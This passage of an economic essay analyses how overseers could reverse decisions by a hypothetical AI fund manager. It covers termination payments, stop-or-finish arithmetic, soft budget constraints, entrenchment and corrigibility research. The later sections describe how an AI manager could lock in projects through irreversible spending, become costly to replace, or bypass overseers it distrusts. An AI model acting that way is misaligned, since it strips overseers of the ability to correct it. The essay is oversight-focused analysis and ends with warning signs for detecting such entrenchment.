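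Overseers would probably find this route difficult, though. *Hazell* concerned the council's own powers, not an employee who had exceeded instructions, and a public fund would ordinarily have the power to buy construction work. If the AI manager broke only an internal spending limit, English law would often still hold the fund to the contract, because a supplier can generally rely on authority that the client appears to have given. A limit would protect the fund better if it were set in a published law.

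That protection would require every supplier to check whether each contract was within the AI manager's powers, and a supplier that made a mistake would lose everything. Parliament had to deal with this worry about council contracts a few years after *Hazell*. Under the Local Government (Contracts) Act 1997, a council can certify that it has the power to make certain long-term contracts, and the other party can then rely on the certificate. If a court still sets the contract aside on a public-law challenge, the Act preserves the contractor's right to compensation.

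### What firms do when a client can change its mind

Even if the overseers pay everything they owe, firms will learn that the fund may withdraw for reasons unrelated to their work. A steelmaker, for example, has little influence over whether parliament trusts the AI that ordered its steel. It may refuse to bid, raise its price, or buy general-purpose machines that it could resell, although specialised ones would do the job better. The fund then pays more for all its projects, including the many good ones that nobody would have cancelled. In an economy where the fund is the main client, a firm also can't spread its risk by working for others. No recovery share includes these costs, because they fall on later contracts.

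Research on policy uncertainty supports part of this argument. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built an index from the number of newspaper articles that mention the economy, uncertainty and government policy together. In their statistical model of the United States, investment fell by about 6 percent after the index rose by as much as it did between 2005–06 and 2011–12. Gulen and Ion (2016) used the same index in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* and found that when it doubled, companies' investment rates fell by about 8.7 percent of their average level. The fall was larger for companies whose investments were hard to reverse and for those that depended more on government spending, and the contractors for a public fund's power station fit both descriptions.

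Bad times can both raise uncertainty and directly reduce investment, and statistical controls may not remove all of that direct effect. Elections provide a cleaner test, because many countries fix their dates well in advance. Julio and Yook (2012), in *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles*, studied 48 countries and found that companies invested 4.8 percent less in election years than in other years, after allowing for economic conditions. Some of that investment was probably only delayed. None of these studies measured what happens when a client may cancel contracts, so the numbers can't be applied directly to an AI manager's suppliers, but they make it hard to believe that firms would ignore the risk of cancellation.

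Saudi Arabia's recent experience is somewhat reassuring. In October 2026, months after the large cancellations at NEOM, Diriyah awarded two hotel contracts worth 2.7 billion riyals. EnterpriseAM reports that the builders had all worked for Diriyah before. So experienced contractors still wanted the PIF's work, although outsiders can't tell how much they raised their prices to cover the risk.

### A price for leaving is also a promise

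A fund can promise to pay firms a stated sum if it cancels their contracts, which is more believable than a promise never to cancel. If overseers override the AI and cancel a contract, the fund keeps its promise by paying, so the override need not make firms trust it less. Contractors know what they will receive if their contract is cancelled, and their banks know what they are lending against.

Suppose a contractor has to buy special machines for 20 million before receiving any money. If the fund cancels at that point, the contractor can resell them for 35 percent of their cost, or 7 million, and loses 13 million. Let the chance of cancellation be 20 percent. With no termination payment, the contractor has to add 3.25 million to its price to break even, because it collects the extra money only in the 80 percent of cases where the work goes ahead:

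0.8 × 3.25 = 0.2 × 13 = 2.6 million

If the contract provides for a payment of 13 million on cancellation, the contractor doesn't need to add anything to its price to cover that risk. The fund then pays 13 million in 20 percent of cases, an average of 2.6 million, which is the same amount the contractor would otherwise have added. Refusing to pay for cancellation therefore saves the fund nothing if contractors judge the risk correctly.

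Contractors might well misjudge the chance of cancellation, since no one has a record of how often overseers override AI fund managers. If they feared a 40 percent chance, they would add about 8.7 million to the price. The fund actually cancels 20 percent of the time, so it would pay an average of 6.9 million extra without a clause setting the price of leaving, but still only 2.6 million with one. Such a clause is worth more to both sides when firms know less about the overseers.

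A good clause can also protect contractors from a client who only wants to replace them with someone cheaper. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes that the 1999 Red Book forbids a client who terminates for convenience from finishing the work itself or hiring another builder to do so. The 2017 edition allows this, but only after the first contractor has received its termination payment. The newer edition would therefore suit overseers who reject the AI manager but still want the plant, since they could pay the contractor and then have the plant finished.

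Exit payments do not work if the fund can escape them too. A ruling like *Hazell* would have voided an exit clause along with the rest of the contract, and an insolvent subsidiary cannot pay what it owes under the clause. The state may also have defences that ordinary clients lack. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Procurement in Times of Fiscal Uncertainty* notes that the American government can sometimes avoid liability for delaying or adding to a contractor's work on the grounds that it acted in its sovereign capacity, meaning as a government and not as a party to the contract. Firms will trust a stated exit price more if the fund itself guarantees payment and the law confirms that it has the power to give that guarantee.

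The payment normally goes to the main contractor, whose commitments to subcontractors don't end when the fund withdraws. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner warn that the contractor has to examine each subcontract separately. A small workshop that bought machines to supply the steelmaker may have no termination clause in its contract. The American formula covers the cost of settling with subcontractors. Overseers should want the same, because otherwise the smallest firms could bear the largest losses relative to their size.

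## Deciding whether to stop or finish a rejected project

If the overseers of the hypothetical fund reverse everything they rejected, they recover or save about two thirds of the money. The amounts in the table are in billions and are based on an assumed multiplier of 5 for the shares, a resale value of 35 percent of cost for the plant and a termination payment of 25 percent for the contracts.

| Decision undone | Committed | Recovered or saved | Lost |
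|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 200 | 187.5 | 12.5 |
| Plant | 200 | 70 | 130 |
| Contracts to finish the plant | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Total | 500 | 332.5 | 167.5 |

Most of the loss comes from the plant. The overseers may be able to avoid part of that loss by finishing the plant, even if they were right to reject it.

### The stop-or-finish rule

The 200 billion already spent on the plant should not affect the decision, except through what the plant would now sell for. The overseers need to compare only what each choice brings from now on. They should finish if

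finished value − remaining cost − harm > salvage value − termination payments

Suppose the finished plant would be worth 180 billion. Completing it costs another 100 billion, so finishing yields 80 billion. Stopping yields 45 billion, the 70 billion from resale minus the 25 billion owed to contractors. If the plant does no harm, finishing leaves the fund 35 billion better off than stopping.

The AI manager was still wrong to start the project, which costs 300 billion in total and produces something worth 180 billion. Finishing it loses 120 billion, but stopping now loses 155 billion.

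Harm is the money value of any damage the finished plant would do. If harm exceeds 35 billion, the overseers should stop. Suppose the plant would pollute a river and cause 2 billion of damage a year for 20 years. That adds up to 40 billion, which favours stopping. If the overseers discount future damage at 3 percent a year, the total falls to about 30 billion, which favours finishing. They presumably discounted the plant's future income to get 180 billion, so they would need a reason to treat the damage differently.

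A universal owner should also subtract the value its other companies would lose to the plant. If the plant won customers from rivals and reduced their value by 60 billion, a fund that owned 60 percent of them would lose 36 billion. Finishing would then yield 44 billion, slightly less than stopping.

The remaining 100 billion might also have a better use. If the fund could afford only one project and could spend the money on railways worth 140 billion, it would have 185 billion after stopping the plant and building the railways, compared with 180 billion after finishing the plant.

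For the country as a whole, most of the termination payment is a transfer from the fund to the contractors, not a loss. In the earlier example, the contractors had spent 8 billion of the 90 billion that the work would cost them, and leaving the site would cost 5 billion. Finishing would yield a net 98 billion after the remaining 82 billion of costs, while stopping would yield a net 65 billion. Finishing is therefore better by 33 billion, nearly the same advantage as for the fund.

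### The point of no return

The point of no return is the amount spent on a bad project beyond which finishing it loses less than stopping it. Let *x* be the amount the fund has spent so far, in billions, out of a total cost of 300. Finishing is better when

180 − (300 − *x*) > 0.35*x* − 25

0.65*x* > 95

*x* > 146 (rounded)

The termination payment brings this point sooner because it makes stopping more expensive. Without the payment, finishing is better only after about 185 billion. A guaranteed termination payment may help contractors trust the fund, but it also gives the overseers less time to usefully stop a project.

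| Spent so far | Finishing yields | Stopping yields | Better choice | Loss on the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −70 | −7.5 | Stop | 57.5 |
| 100 | −20 | 10 | Stop | 90 |
| 146 | 26 | 26 | Either | 120 |
| 200 | 80 | 45 | Finish | 120 |
| 250 | 130 | 62.5 | Finish | 120 |

Suppose construction costs 10 billion a month, and the overseers first have doubts when the fund has spent 100 billion. If they investigate for six months while the work continues, the fund will have spent 160 billion by the time they decide. They will then be right to finish the plant, but it will lose 120 billion instead of 90. Pausing construction during the investigation could avoid this extra loss, although the contractors might charge for waiting.

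A more specialised plant resells for less, so it reaches the point of no return sooner. That point comes at 132 billion of spending if the plant resells for 28 percent of its cost, like the aerospace equipment in California, and at 190 billion if it resells for 50 percent, the average for electricity and gas companies. Each billion of damage from the project delays the point by about 1.5 billion. These figures treat the termination payment as fixed, but a real payment would change as the work progressed.

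### Two American nuclear projects

The owners of two pairs of half-built nuclear reactors faced this decision in 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *Rising Costs and Delays Doom New Nuclear Reactors in South Carolina* recounts that Westinghouse was building two reactors at V.C. Summer in South Carolina and two at Vogtle in Georgia when it filed for bankruptcy in March. All four had the same design.

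The owners of V.C. Summer stopped work on 31 July. One of them, the state-owned utility Santee Cooper, had spent about 4.7 billion dollars on its share and expected the total to reach 11.4 billion, according to ENR, an engineering magazine. Under the stop-or-finish rule, it had to ask whether its share of two working reactors was worth another 6.7 billion. *SCANA, Santee Cooper Halt V. C. Summer Nuclear Plant Construction* (Davis, 2017) reports that the two owners separately studied what finishing would cost. Santee Cooper was the first to decide to suspend the work, while its partner SCANA had considered finishing one reactor.

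In Georgia, the owners recommended continuing, based on their own assessment of completion and cancellation costs (Georgia CEO, *Georgia Power CEO Provides Overview of Recommendation to Move Forward*, 2017). Staff at the state's utility regulator disagreed, calculating that finishing would cost customers $1.6 billion more than getting the energy from other sources (Society of Environmental Journalists, *Georgia Regulators Question Economics Of Completing Nuclear Plant*). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the staff advised the regulator not to pay more than it would cost to halt the project "and build something else instead".

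The staff's method closely matches the stop-or-finish rule. In testimony to the Georgia Public Service Commission, they explained that an analysis of the cost to complete should include only future costs, because it is meant to determine whether finishing is economic. They separately calculated whether the project was economic over its whole life, with past costs included. Overseers would need both calculations, the first to decide what to do with the plant and the second to help judge the AI manager.

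The commission voted in December 2017 to continue, according to the Nuclear Information & Resource Service, a group that opposes nuclear power. Both Vogtle reactors have since entered service, by which time Georgia Power, the lead utility, expected to have spent $10.188 billion on them. Albany CEO's *PSC's Public Interest Advocacy Staff & Georgia Power Reach Agreement on Vogtle* (2023) describes a proposed settlement under which customers would pay for at most $7.562 billion of this.

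The outcome does not show whether the commission chose well, because nobody can observe what the alternative would have cost. The settlement only divides the cost between customers and the company. Power Magazine's *Georgia Regulators* reports that in 2017 the staff would accept completion if Georgia Power changed its conditions. Such a change can make finishing worthwhile for customers without making the reactors cheaper. A public fund that owns the whole plant has no other shareholders to bear part of the loss.

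### Why a single funder keeps paying for bad projects

Even when finishing a bad project is the right decision each time, doing so routinely can be a mistake, because people who expect the funder to finish whatever it starts will propose more bad projects. Economists call this problem the soft budget constraint. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term to describe state firms in socialist economies, whose managers knew the government would cover their losses. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines the problem more generally as one in which a funder cannot hold an enterprise to a fixed budget and ends up giving it more than would have seemed efficient at the start.

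Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, modeled how this happens. Every project needs 1 unit of money per period. Good projects finish in one period and make a profit, while poor projects take two periods and return less than they cost. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after lending the first unit. She gains personally from completing even a poor project, perhaps in reputation, but loses if the bank stops it halfway. The bank can pay to supervise a poor project, which improves its chances.

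Suppose a successful poor project pays 3, a failed one pays nothing, and raising the chance of success to *p* costs the bank 1.875 × *p*² in supervision. The bank does best by choosing a chance of 80 percent, which gives an expected return of 2.4, or 1.2 after supervision costs. It would never knowingly lend 2 to get 1.2 back. But once it has lent the first unit, it loses 1 by stopping and only 0.8 by continuing, so it lends the second. Entrepreneurs with poor projects expect this and apply for loans.

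Suppose instead that two banks have 1 unit each. The first has to borrow another unit from the second, which cannot see how well the first has supervised the project. If the second bank believes the chance of success is 80 percent, it asks for 1.25 if the project succeeds, so that it gets 1 back on average. That leaves the first bank only 1.75 of the 3, so it would supervise just enough for a 47 percent chance. If the second bank foresees this, it asks for 2.14, which would reduce the chance to 23 percent. It would then need more than 4 to break even, but the project never pays more than 3. The second bank therefore refuses to lend, and the project stops. Entrepreneurs with poor projects expect this, so they never apply.

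Dispersed funding therefore discourages bad projects by making it less profitable to rescue them, but only within limits. If a poor project is still worth completing under the weaker supervision, the second bank will lend, and bad projects will get money under either system. If it isn't worth completing even under the best supervision, a single bank will stop it too.

A funder that cares about more than profit has an even softer budget constraint. Dewatripont and Maskin show that a central funder that counts the entrepreneur's own benefit will continue more poor projects than a bank that counts only its profit. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) extends this to governments that care about jobs. A fund that owns most of an economy on behalf of its citizens should care about jobs, so stopping a project may be particularly hard for it.

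Dewatripont and Maskin also note that a funder's available cash matters, not its total size. A large fund whose money is all tied up could not easily rescue a plant. But the invented fund receives dividends from 60 percent of the listed market, so it can probably find the money to finish almost anything.

#### The cost of dispersed funding

Splitting up the fund's money would have a serious disadvantage, because it could deter good long-term projects. In an extension of the model, some two-period projects are very profitable, but after the first period banks can't tell them from poor ones. If small banks assume that any unfinished project is probably poor, they won't lend the second unit. Good entrepreneurs then choose quick projects with modest profits, which confirms the banks' assumption.

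This can happen even if almost all entrepreneurs are good. Suppose 90 percent are, and that a quick project earns a profit of 0.3 while a long one costs 2 and returns 3. With small banks, the average profit per entrepreneur is 0.27, counting the poor ones who never apply. Large banks would fund everybody's long projects, and the average profit would be 0.7 even if every poor project returned nothing. A public fund that wants railways and power stations might therefore do better to finish some bad projects than to have no long ones.

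Dewatripont and Maskin think this may help explain why German and Japanese companies, which relied more on large banks, seemed less focused on short-term returns than American and British ones. They call the model highly stylised, and the countries differed in many other ways.

#### A reputation for stopping

A funder might also deter bad projects by becoming known for stopping them. Maskin admits that the models rest on an unexplained assumption that such a reputation fails. The idea deserves more attention for a fund that invests for decades. Stopping the plant costs the invented fund 35 billion more than finishing it. Stopping would be worth that extra cost if it had at least a 29 percent chance of preventing another project that would lose 120 billion.

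However, the reputation only matters if somebody responds to it. Company managers and ministers who propose projects might learn from one cancelled plant. An AI manager would learn from the cancellation only if its designers or overseers told it and it took that into account, and its replacement might have to learn again.

### How spending can bind the overseers

The overseers resemble the bank, and the AI manager resembles the entrepreneur, since the manager knows more about the plant than the overseers do. This comparison is an inference, and it is imperfect because an AI manager may gain nothing from completing a project. But the manager's motives don't affect the arithmetic of stopping or finishing.

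Suppose the law lets the overseers cancel any project at any time, but the AI manager has already spent 200 billion on the plant. Their best choice is now to complete it, even though they rejected it and could still legally cancel it. By spending the money, the AI manager has largely decided the matter, whether or not it spent quickly for that purpose.

The overseers can still stop the project if they pay the extra cost. In the example, stopping costs them 35 billion more than finishing, or 67.5 billion more if the fund has spent 250 billion by the time they act. The overseers therefore can't tell much about their real power from an override clause in the fund's law unless they also know how much using it would cost.

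Involving another funder might restore some of that power, but only if finishing the plant becomes much less attractive. Without the second funder, finishing is better as long as the completed plant is worth more than 145 billion. Weaker supervision would have to reduce the plant's value of 180 billion by about a fifth before the two funders preferred to stop. An outside lender who could inspect the plant thoroughly might lend the fund the money to finish it.

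### Relying on the manager's estimate

The finished value is probably the hardest figure in the stop-or-finish rule to check. The overseers can ask contractors for prices and equipment dealers for bids, but the value of a plant that does not exist yet is a forecast. The AI manager may be the only one that has studied that value closely, and the overseers have just rejected its judgement.

Fairly small errors can reverse the decision. If the finished plant is worth 10 percent less than the AI manager estimated, and completing it costs 20 percent more, finishing yields 42 billion and stopping yields 45 billion. The estimated cost of V.C. Summer's two reactors rose much more than 20 percent, from 9.8 billion dollars to about 25 billion, according to ENR.

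A manager's reports may also be dishonest. Stephen Byrne, who had overseen the V.C. Summer construction as a SCANA executive, pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud over the project, according to Nuclear News' *“Summer time” again?*. In Georgia, the regulator's staff complained that Georgia Power had not accurately informed the commission of problems with its own project. RTO Insider quotes the staff as saying that, with better information, the commission could have decided earlier, "when sunk costs were not so daunting an issue". Georgia Power's parent company disputed the staff's criticisms.

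Harsh penalties for failure may make the reports worse. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Aghion, Bolton and Fries in which bank managers expect to lose their jobs if they admit to bad loans, so they hide the losses by lending more to the same borrowers. Overseers who replace an AI manager after every failed project could get similarly misleading estimates if it has any tendency to avoid being replaced.

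The overseers should therefore commission an estimate from someone who had no part in choosing the project. They could also invite outside companies to bid for the site and the contracts. A company that believed the 180 billion estimate would pay up to 80 billion to take over the project and finish it. If nobody offered even 45 billion, that would suggest the estimate was too high, although in an economy with one dominant owner, nobody else may have enough money to bid.

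### Continuing only because money was spent

People also often finish bad projects because they don't want to have wasted what they spent, which psychologists call the sunk-cost fallacy. The soft budget constraint is different because the funder in Dewatripont and Maskin's model compares only future costs and returns. Overseers could easily mistake one for the other, since in both cases they keep paying for a project they regret.

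An AI system advising on the decision might make this mistake too. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave the OpenAI model o4-mini 10 million dollars to invest in one of two company divisions, then 20 million to divide between them. When its first choice had done badly, the model gave that division only 4.65 million of the 20 million on average, which is roughly the opposite of the sunk-cost fallacy.

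The model did much worse in other settings. When two copies discussed the investment as equals, 99.2 percent of trials ended with more money for the failing division, compared with 46.2 percent when one copy advised and the other decided. This result needs to be replicated because the experiment's published averages are inconsistent. In another test, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades and whose stock options depended on it. It gave that division 69 percent of the money on average. The options gave the character a personal reason to fund the division, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of past spending.

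Later studies of other models disagree. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, whereas earlier spending makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that two of the models tested kept to their goals about as much as people do, while others ranged between extremes.

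Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a record of failed work keeps an agent from changing its approach. They gave agents a search puzzle and a history of ten unproductive steps. Claude Opus 5 switched to a productive approach 15 percentage points less often with this history than with a neutral one of the same length. The drop was 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 63.5 for Qwen3-Next and zero for MiniMax M2.5. Telling the agents that somebody else had done the failed work made no detectable difference.

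The last result comes from a search puzzle, which is very different from a 300 billion plant, but it suggests that overseers can't rely on a new AI manager to judge its predecessor's projects afresh. When a system compares stopping with finishing, overseers could give it only the figures in the rule, leaving out how much the fund has spent and who chose the project. A different system could use the full record to investigate what went wrong.

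Hiding the past spending would also protect against the opposite mistake. Overseers who have just discovered that an AI manager wasted 120 billion may want to stop its plant as a matter of principle. In the example, stopping it would waste another 35 billion.

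## Checking whether the manager has made itself costly to correct

Even if overseers were right to reject a plant, finishing it may be their best option once the AI manager has spent so much on it. If nobody else could run the plant as well, keeping the AI manager may also be their best option. Overseers therefore need to know how much replacing the manager would cost and whether it has raised that cost on purpose. They can estimate the cost, but the motive is much harder to establish because good long-term investment can raise the cost too.

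### Investments that suit only the present manager

A manager-specific investment is worth more under the present manager than under any replacement. Shleifer and Vishny (1989) argue in *Management Entrenchment* that company executives make too many of these investments, because they are spending the shareholders' money and the investments make them expensive to replace. Suppose a railway company has spare cash, and its shareholders would gain most from a dividend. A chief executive who is good at running railways will upgrade the railway instead, since a bigger railway needs that skill more. A secretary can also become hard to replace by creating a filing system that nobody else understands.

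In the model, a manager invests an amount *I*, and the investment earns *a* × *B*(*I*), where *a* is the ability of whoever runs it. Each extra unit of money adds less to *B* than the one before. The present manager has ability *a*ₘ, and the best replacement has a lower ability, *a*ᵣ. Nobody can resell the assets, so once the manager has spent the money, the board ignores that spending, as in the stop-or-finish rule, and compares only what the investment would earn under each manager from then on. The present manager can therefore demand a share *s* of the difference as pay.

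The shareholders want investment to stop when one more unit of money earns exactly one unit, so that *a*ₘ*B*′(*I*) = 1. A manager who owns a fraction β of the company stops only when

β[*a*ₘ*B*′(*I*) − 1] + (1 − β)*s*(*a*ₘ − *a*ᵣ)*B*′(*I*) = 0

At the shareholders' preferred amount, the first term is zero but the second is still positive, because a bigger investment widens the gap between the manager and the replacement. The manager therefore invests more than the shareholders prefer.

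In an invented example, *B*(*I*) is the square root of *I*, the abilities are 20 and 16, and the manager is paid a quarter of the gap. Amounts are in millions.

| | Best for shareholders | Manager owns 20% | Manager owns 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested | 100 | 144 | 380 |
| Value after the cost of investing, before pay | 100 | 96 | 10 |
| Earnings lost by replacing the manager | 40 | 48 | 78 |
| Manager's pay | 10 | 12 | 19.5 |

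With a 5 percent stake, the manager destroys 90 million of value to earn 9.5 million more in pay. A real board or hostile bidder would probably step in before then, but the example shows why Shleifer and Vishny think fairly small personal gains can cause very large losses.

An investment protects the manager more when it is harder to undo. Hiring staff gives little protection because a replacement manager can dismiss them, while building a specialised plant that would resell at a large loss gives much more.

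If any competent manager could run the invented fund's plant, overseers could replace the AI manager and still get the net 80 billion from finishing it. But suppose the plant depends on control software that only the AI manager runs well, so it would be worth 140 billion under a replacement instead of 180 billion. Finishing it without the AI manager would then yield a net 40 billion, less than the 45 billion from stopping. The overseers would do better to stop, so removing the AI manager would cost the fund 35 billion, the difference between 80 billion and 45 billion.

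Contracts can also protect a manager from being replaced. Shleifer and Vishny mention loans that fall due if the management changes. A board can at least read and refuse such terms. Unwritten promises worry them more, because the other side may trust the manager personally and not the company. The film director Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left. An AI manager could similarly win suppliers' trust with assurances that its replacement might not know about or keep.

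Shleifer and Vishny cite evidence that fits their theory, such as takeovers that lowered the buyer's value, especially where managers owned few shares. They concede that it would be extremely difficult to rule out the simpler explanation that managers do whatever they enjoy. They also accept that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for shareholders.

### Why owners keep a manager whose plan is failing

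Owners may keep a failing manager even when a replacement would be just as capable. Casamatta and Guembel (2007), in *Managerial Legacies, Entrenchment and Strategic Inertia*, attribute this to the manager's reputation. The manager who chose a strategy wants it to succeed because success would prove the choice right. A successor gets no credit for the choice, so has to be paid more to make the same effort.

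Suppose hard work costs a manager 1 million and raises the chance that a good strategy succeeds from 40 to 80 percent, while a bad strategy always fails. After a poor year, the owners think the strategy has a 50 percent chance of being good. Hard work then adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, so a new manager needs a success bonus of 5 million to work hard. If the old manager values a restored reputation at 2 million, a bonus of 3 million is enough. The owners therefore keep the old manager. The old manager could have predicted this, so the threat of dismissal was never very credible.

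The same concern for reputation gives the manager a reason to want a new strategy to fail, because its failure would make the old one look better. In the model, the owners therefore always replace the manager when they change the strategy. Since new managers cost more, owners sometimes keep a strategy they know is probably worse. Casamatta and Guembel give the example of Jürgen Schrempp, who kept running the carmaker DaimlerChrysler through years of poor results. His successor took over in 2006 and abandoned Schrempp's plan for a worldwide group. Casamatta and Guembel acknowledge that the successor may just have been better suited to the new plan.

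The part of the argument about pay doesn't apply to an AI manager, which needs no bonus, but the conflict of interest might. If overseers judge the AI by whether its original forecasts come true, it will look better if the reversal of its plans goes badly. This is a reason to have someone else carry out the reversal.

### Durable projects as a bind on successors

A manager can also protect a plan without protecting its own position. Glazer (1989) argues in *Politics and the choice of durability* that a political majority that doubts whether later majorities will support its programme has a reason to choose a durable project, even one that costs more than it should.

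Suppose a majority values a ferry service at 10 a year for two years. It can hire a boat for 6 a year or buy one that lasts both years for 13. If it were sure the service would continue, it would hire, because hiring yields a net benefit of 8 and buying yields 7. If it sees a 50 percent chance that next year's majority will refuse to pay, hiring is worth only 6 on average. Buying is still worth 7, as long as the next majority has no reason to scrap the boat. Levmore makes a related point about public spending in *Interest groups and the durability of law*. He thinks such spending particularly attracts its beneficiaries when it creates physical assets that later lawmakers have no reason to dismantle.

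In Callander and Raiha's (2017) model of repeated elections with durable policy, a government that answers to voters invests too little and deliberately wastes money on projects it never puts into effect. Overseers who looked only for oversized plants could miss that kind of waste.

A manager can also have an honest reason to make cancellation expensive. Glazer and Proost (2008), in *Signaling Commitment by Excessive Spending*, show that a leader who highly values a project can prove it by committing to a minimum level of spending, even if cancelling would then be wasteful. This makes other people more willing to rely on the policy. An AI manager might make such a commitment to persuade a steelmaker to build a mill, and the overseers might approve.

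### An AI manager needs no wish to survive

An executive in these models wants pay and a majority wants its ferry, but an AI manager might protect its plans simply because it pursues high long-run returns. Suppose it can choose between a project that returns 10 if it goes ahead and 2 if the overseers stop it halfway, and a second project that returns 8 and would cost so much to stop that the overseers would never do it. If the AI manager puts the chance of an override at 30 percent, it expects the first project to return 7.6 on average, so it chooses the second. This calculation doesn't include the AI manager's own survival, and the manager could accept replacement the next day without affecting the project.

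The calculation treats an override as lost return. But the overseers may have a good reason to stop the first project, such as pollution that the AI manager's figures leave out. If the second project pollutes just as much, they will no longer be able to afford to stop it.

An AI system could develop this tendency without ever making the calculation. Suppose its developers run several versions through simulated decades of investing and keep the one with the highest returns. Versions will tend to score badly if the simulated overseers reverse their plans, so the developers may end up with one that favours commitments that are hard to undo. Training a system on returns does not guarantee that it will pursue returns in every situation, so some AI managers may not develop this tendency, but the possibility is a reason to check for it.

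### Corrigibility and money already spent

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction without acting to prevent it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires at least four things of such an agent. It must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it builds other systems. Corrigibility is therefore narrower than correctability, which also covers what the agent has already done.

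They studied a simple version of the problem, in which an agent acts, the programmers may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. If the agent gets too little reward for shutting down, it has a reason to prevent the press. If it gets too much, it has a reason to cause one. One proposed solution, called utility indifference, adds a correction to the shutdown reward:

correction = expected reward if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown reward if somebody does

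Making an AI manager indifferent to being overridden resembles the generous severance pay that Shleifer and Vishny suggest for executives, since in both cases the manager loses less by being removed. An indifferent manager would not give up anything to change the chance of an override, so it would have no reason to choose a worse project just to deter one.

An indifferent manager would also have no reason to keep its projects reversible. Soares and colleagues prove that before the shutdown button is pressed, an indifferent agent acts exactly as if nobody will press it. Suppose the manager must choose between two factories. The first is worth 101 if work continues and nothing if the overseers stop it, while the second is worth 100 if work continues and 90 if they stop it. The indifferent manager chooses the first, even if an override is almost certain. In Soares and colleagues' example, an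 agent in charge of a building project would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make its heavy machinery obey a shutdown command.

An indifferent manager might also take reckless gambles. Suppose a mine costs 100 and has a 10 percent chance of containing ore worth 300, and the overseers will override the manager if there is no ore. On average, the mine loses 70. But the manager considers only the case without an override, in which there is always ore, so it calculates a profit of 200. Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about the button might solve this problem, but that the neglect of shutdown behaviour is harder to fix.

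They also ask what an agent should do if it receives the shutdown command while constructing a building. Dropping control of the machinery could endanger people nearby, but taking everything down would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days. They leave the question open. Winding down a fund's plants and contracts could take years.

Later definitions come somewhat closer to the overseers' problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lets the right shutdown behaviour depend on the circumstances, which could include a half-built plant. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a form of corrigibility that implies both shutting down properly and avoiding harm to the user. Corrigibility in its original sense does not guarantee that the user avoids harm. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that corrigibility and net benefit to humans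 are logically independent, so an AI manager could accept every correction and still leave the fund worse off.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a robot would have an incentive to keep its off switch. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. It tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. A rational human allows the action only if it is good, so the robot expects to do at least as well by waiting as by choosing either of the other options.

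Suppose an AI manager thinks a project has a 60 percent chance of gaining the public 50 billion and a 40 percent chance of costing it 50 billion. Acting at once is worth 10 billion on average. Waiting for the overseers to decide is worth 30 billion on average if they always judge correctly, because they block the project whenever it is bad. If they judge wrongly 30 percent of the time, waiting is still worth 15 billion.

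At an error rate of 40 percent, waiting is worth no more than acting. If the AI manager were 90 percent sure the project was good, waiting would be better only if the overseers erred less than 10 percent of the time. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the manager defers only to people who are less likely to be wrong than it is. A confident AI manager that thinks little of its overseers' judgement therefore has a reason to bypass them. Making it less sure of itself would help, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

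As *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, the result also requires that the robot already be trying to serve the human, which is itself hard to achieve. It further assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even a well-meaning agent to resist shutdown. An AI manager would usually know more about its projects than the overseers do.

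For a fund, the game's most important assumption is that there is only one decision, and that switching off then is always worth zero. If the AI manager spends 200 billion on the plant before asking whether to continue, rational overseers will tell it to finish, although they would have refused the project at the start. In the game, spending that money without asking would count as bypassing oversight, but an AI manager has the authority to do it.

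Neither model covers an agent that accepts shutdown after its investments have settled the outcome. Soares and colleagues' model includes an action before the shutdown button can be pressed, but an agent could meet their requirements by completing an irreversible project and then stopping when told. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future work. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent certain of its goal and its competence gains from making overrides less likely, but explicitly sets aside goals that an irreversible process can reach without the agent.

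### Warning signs in a portfolio

Overseers could look for four signs that an AI manager has made its decisions hard to undo. They are inferred from the work on executives and governments, and each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | What to measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending speeds up before a review | Monthly spending against the original schedule | Good weather or cheap materials |
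| Contracts outlast reviews | Money due after the next review that the fund cannot cancel | Railways and power stations take years to build |
| Unusually large termination payments | The payment against the contractor's likely loss | The contractor had to buy special machines |
| Only this system can run an asset | Results when another system or a human team runs it | The AI manager really is better at the job |

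A modest increase in spending can change a review's result. The plant's point of no return came after 146 billion of spending. At 10 billion a month, the fund would have spent 120 billion by a review after one year, and the overseers would do best to stop the project. At 13 billion a month, it would have spent 156 billion, and they would do best to finish it. The overseers should therefore estimate when each large project will pass its point of no return and hold the review before then. They could also hold some unannounced reviews. If spending regularly rises before announced reviews but not before unannounced ones, good weather is unlikely to be the cause.

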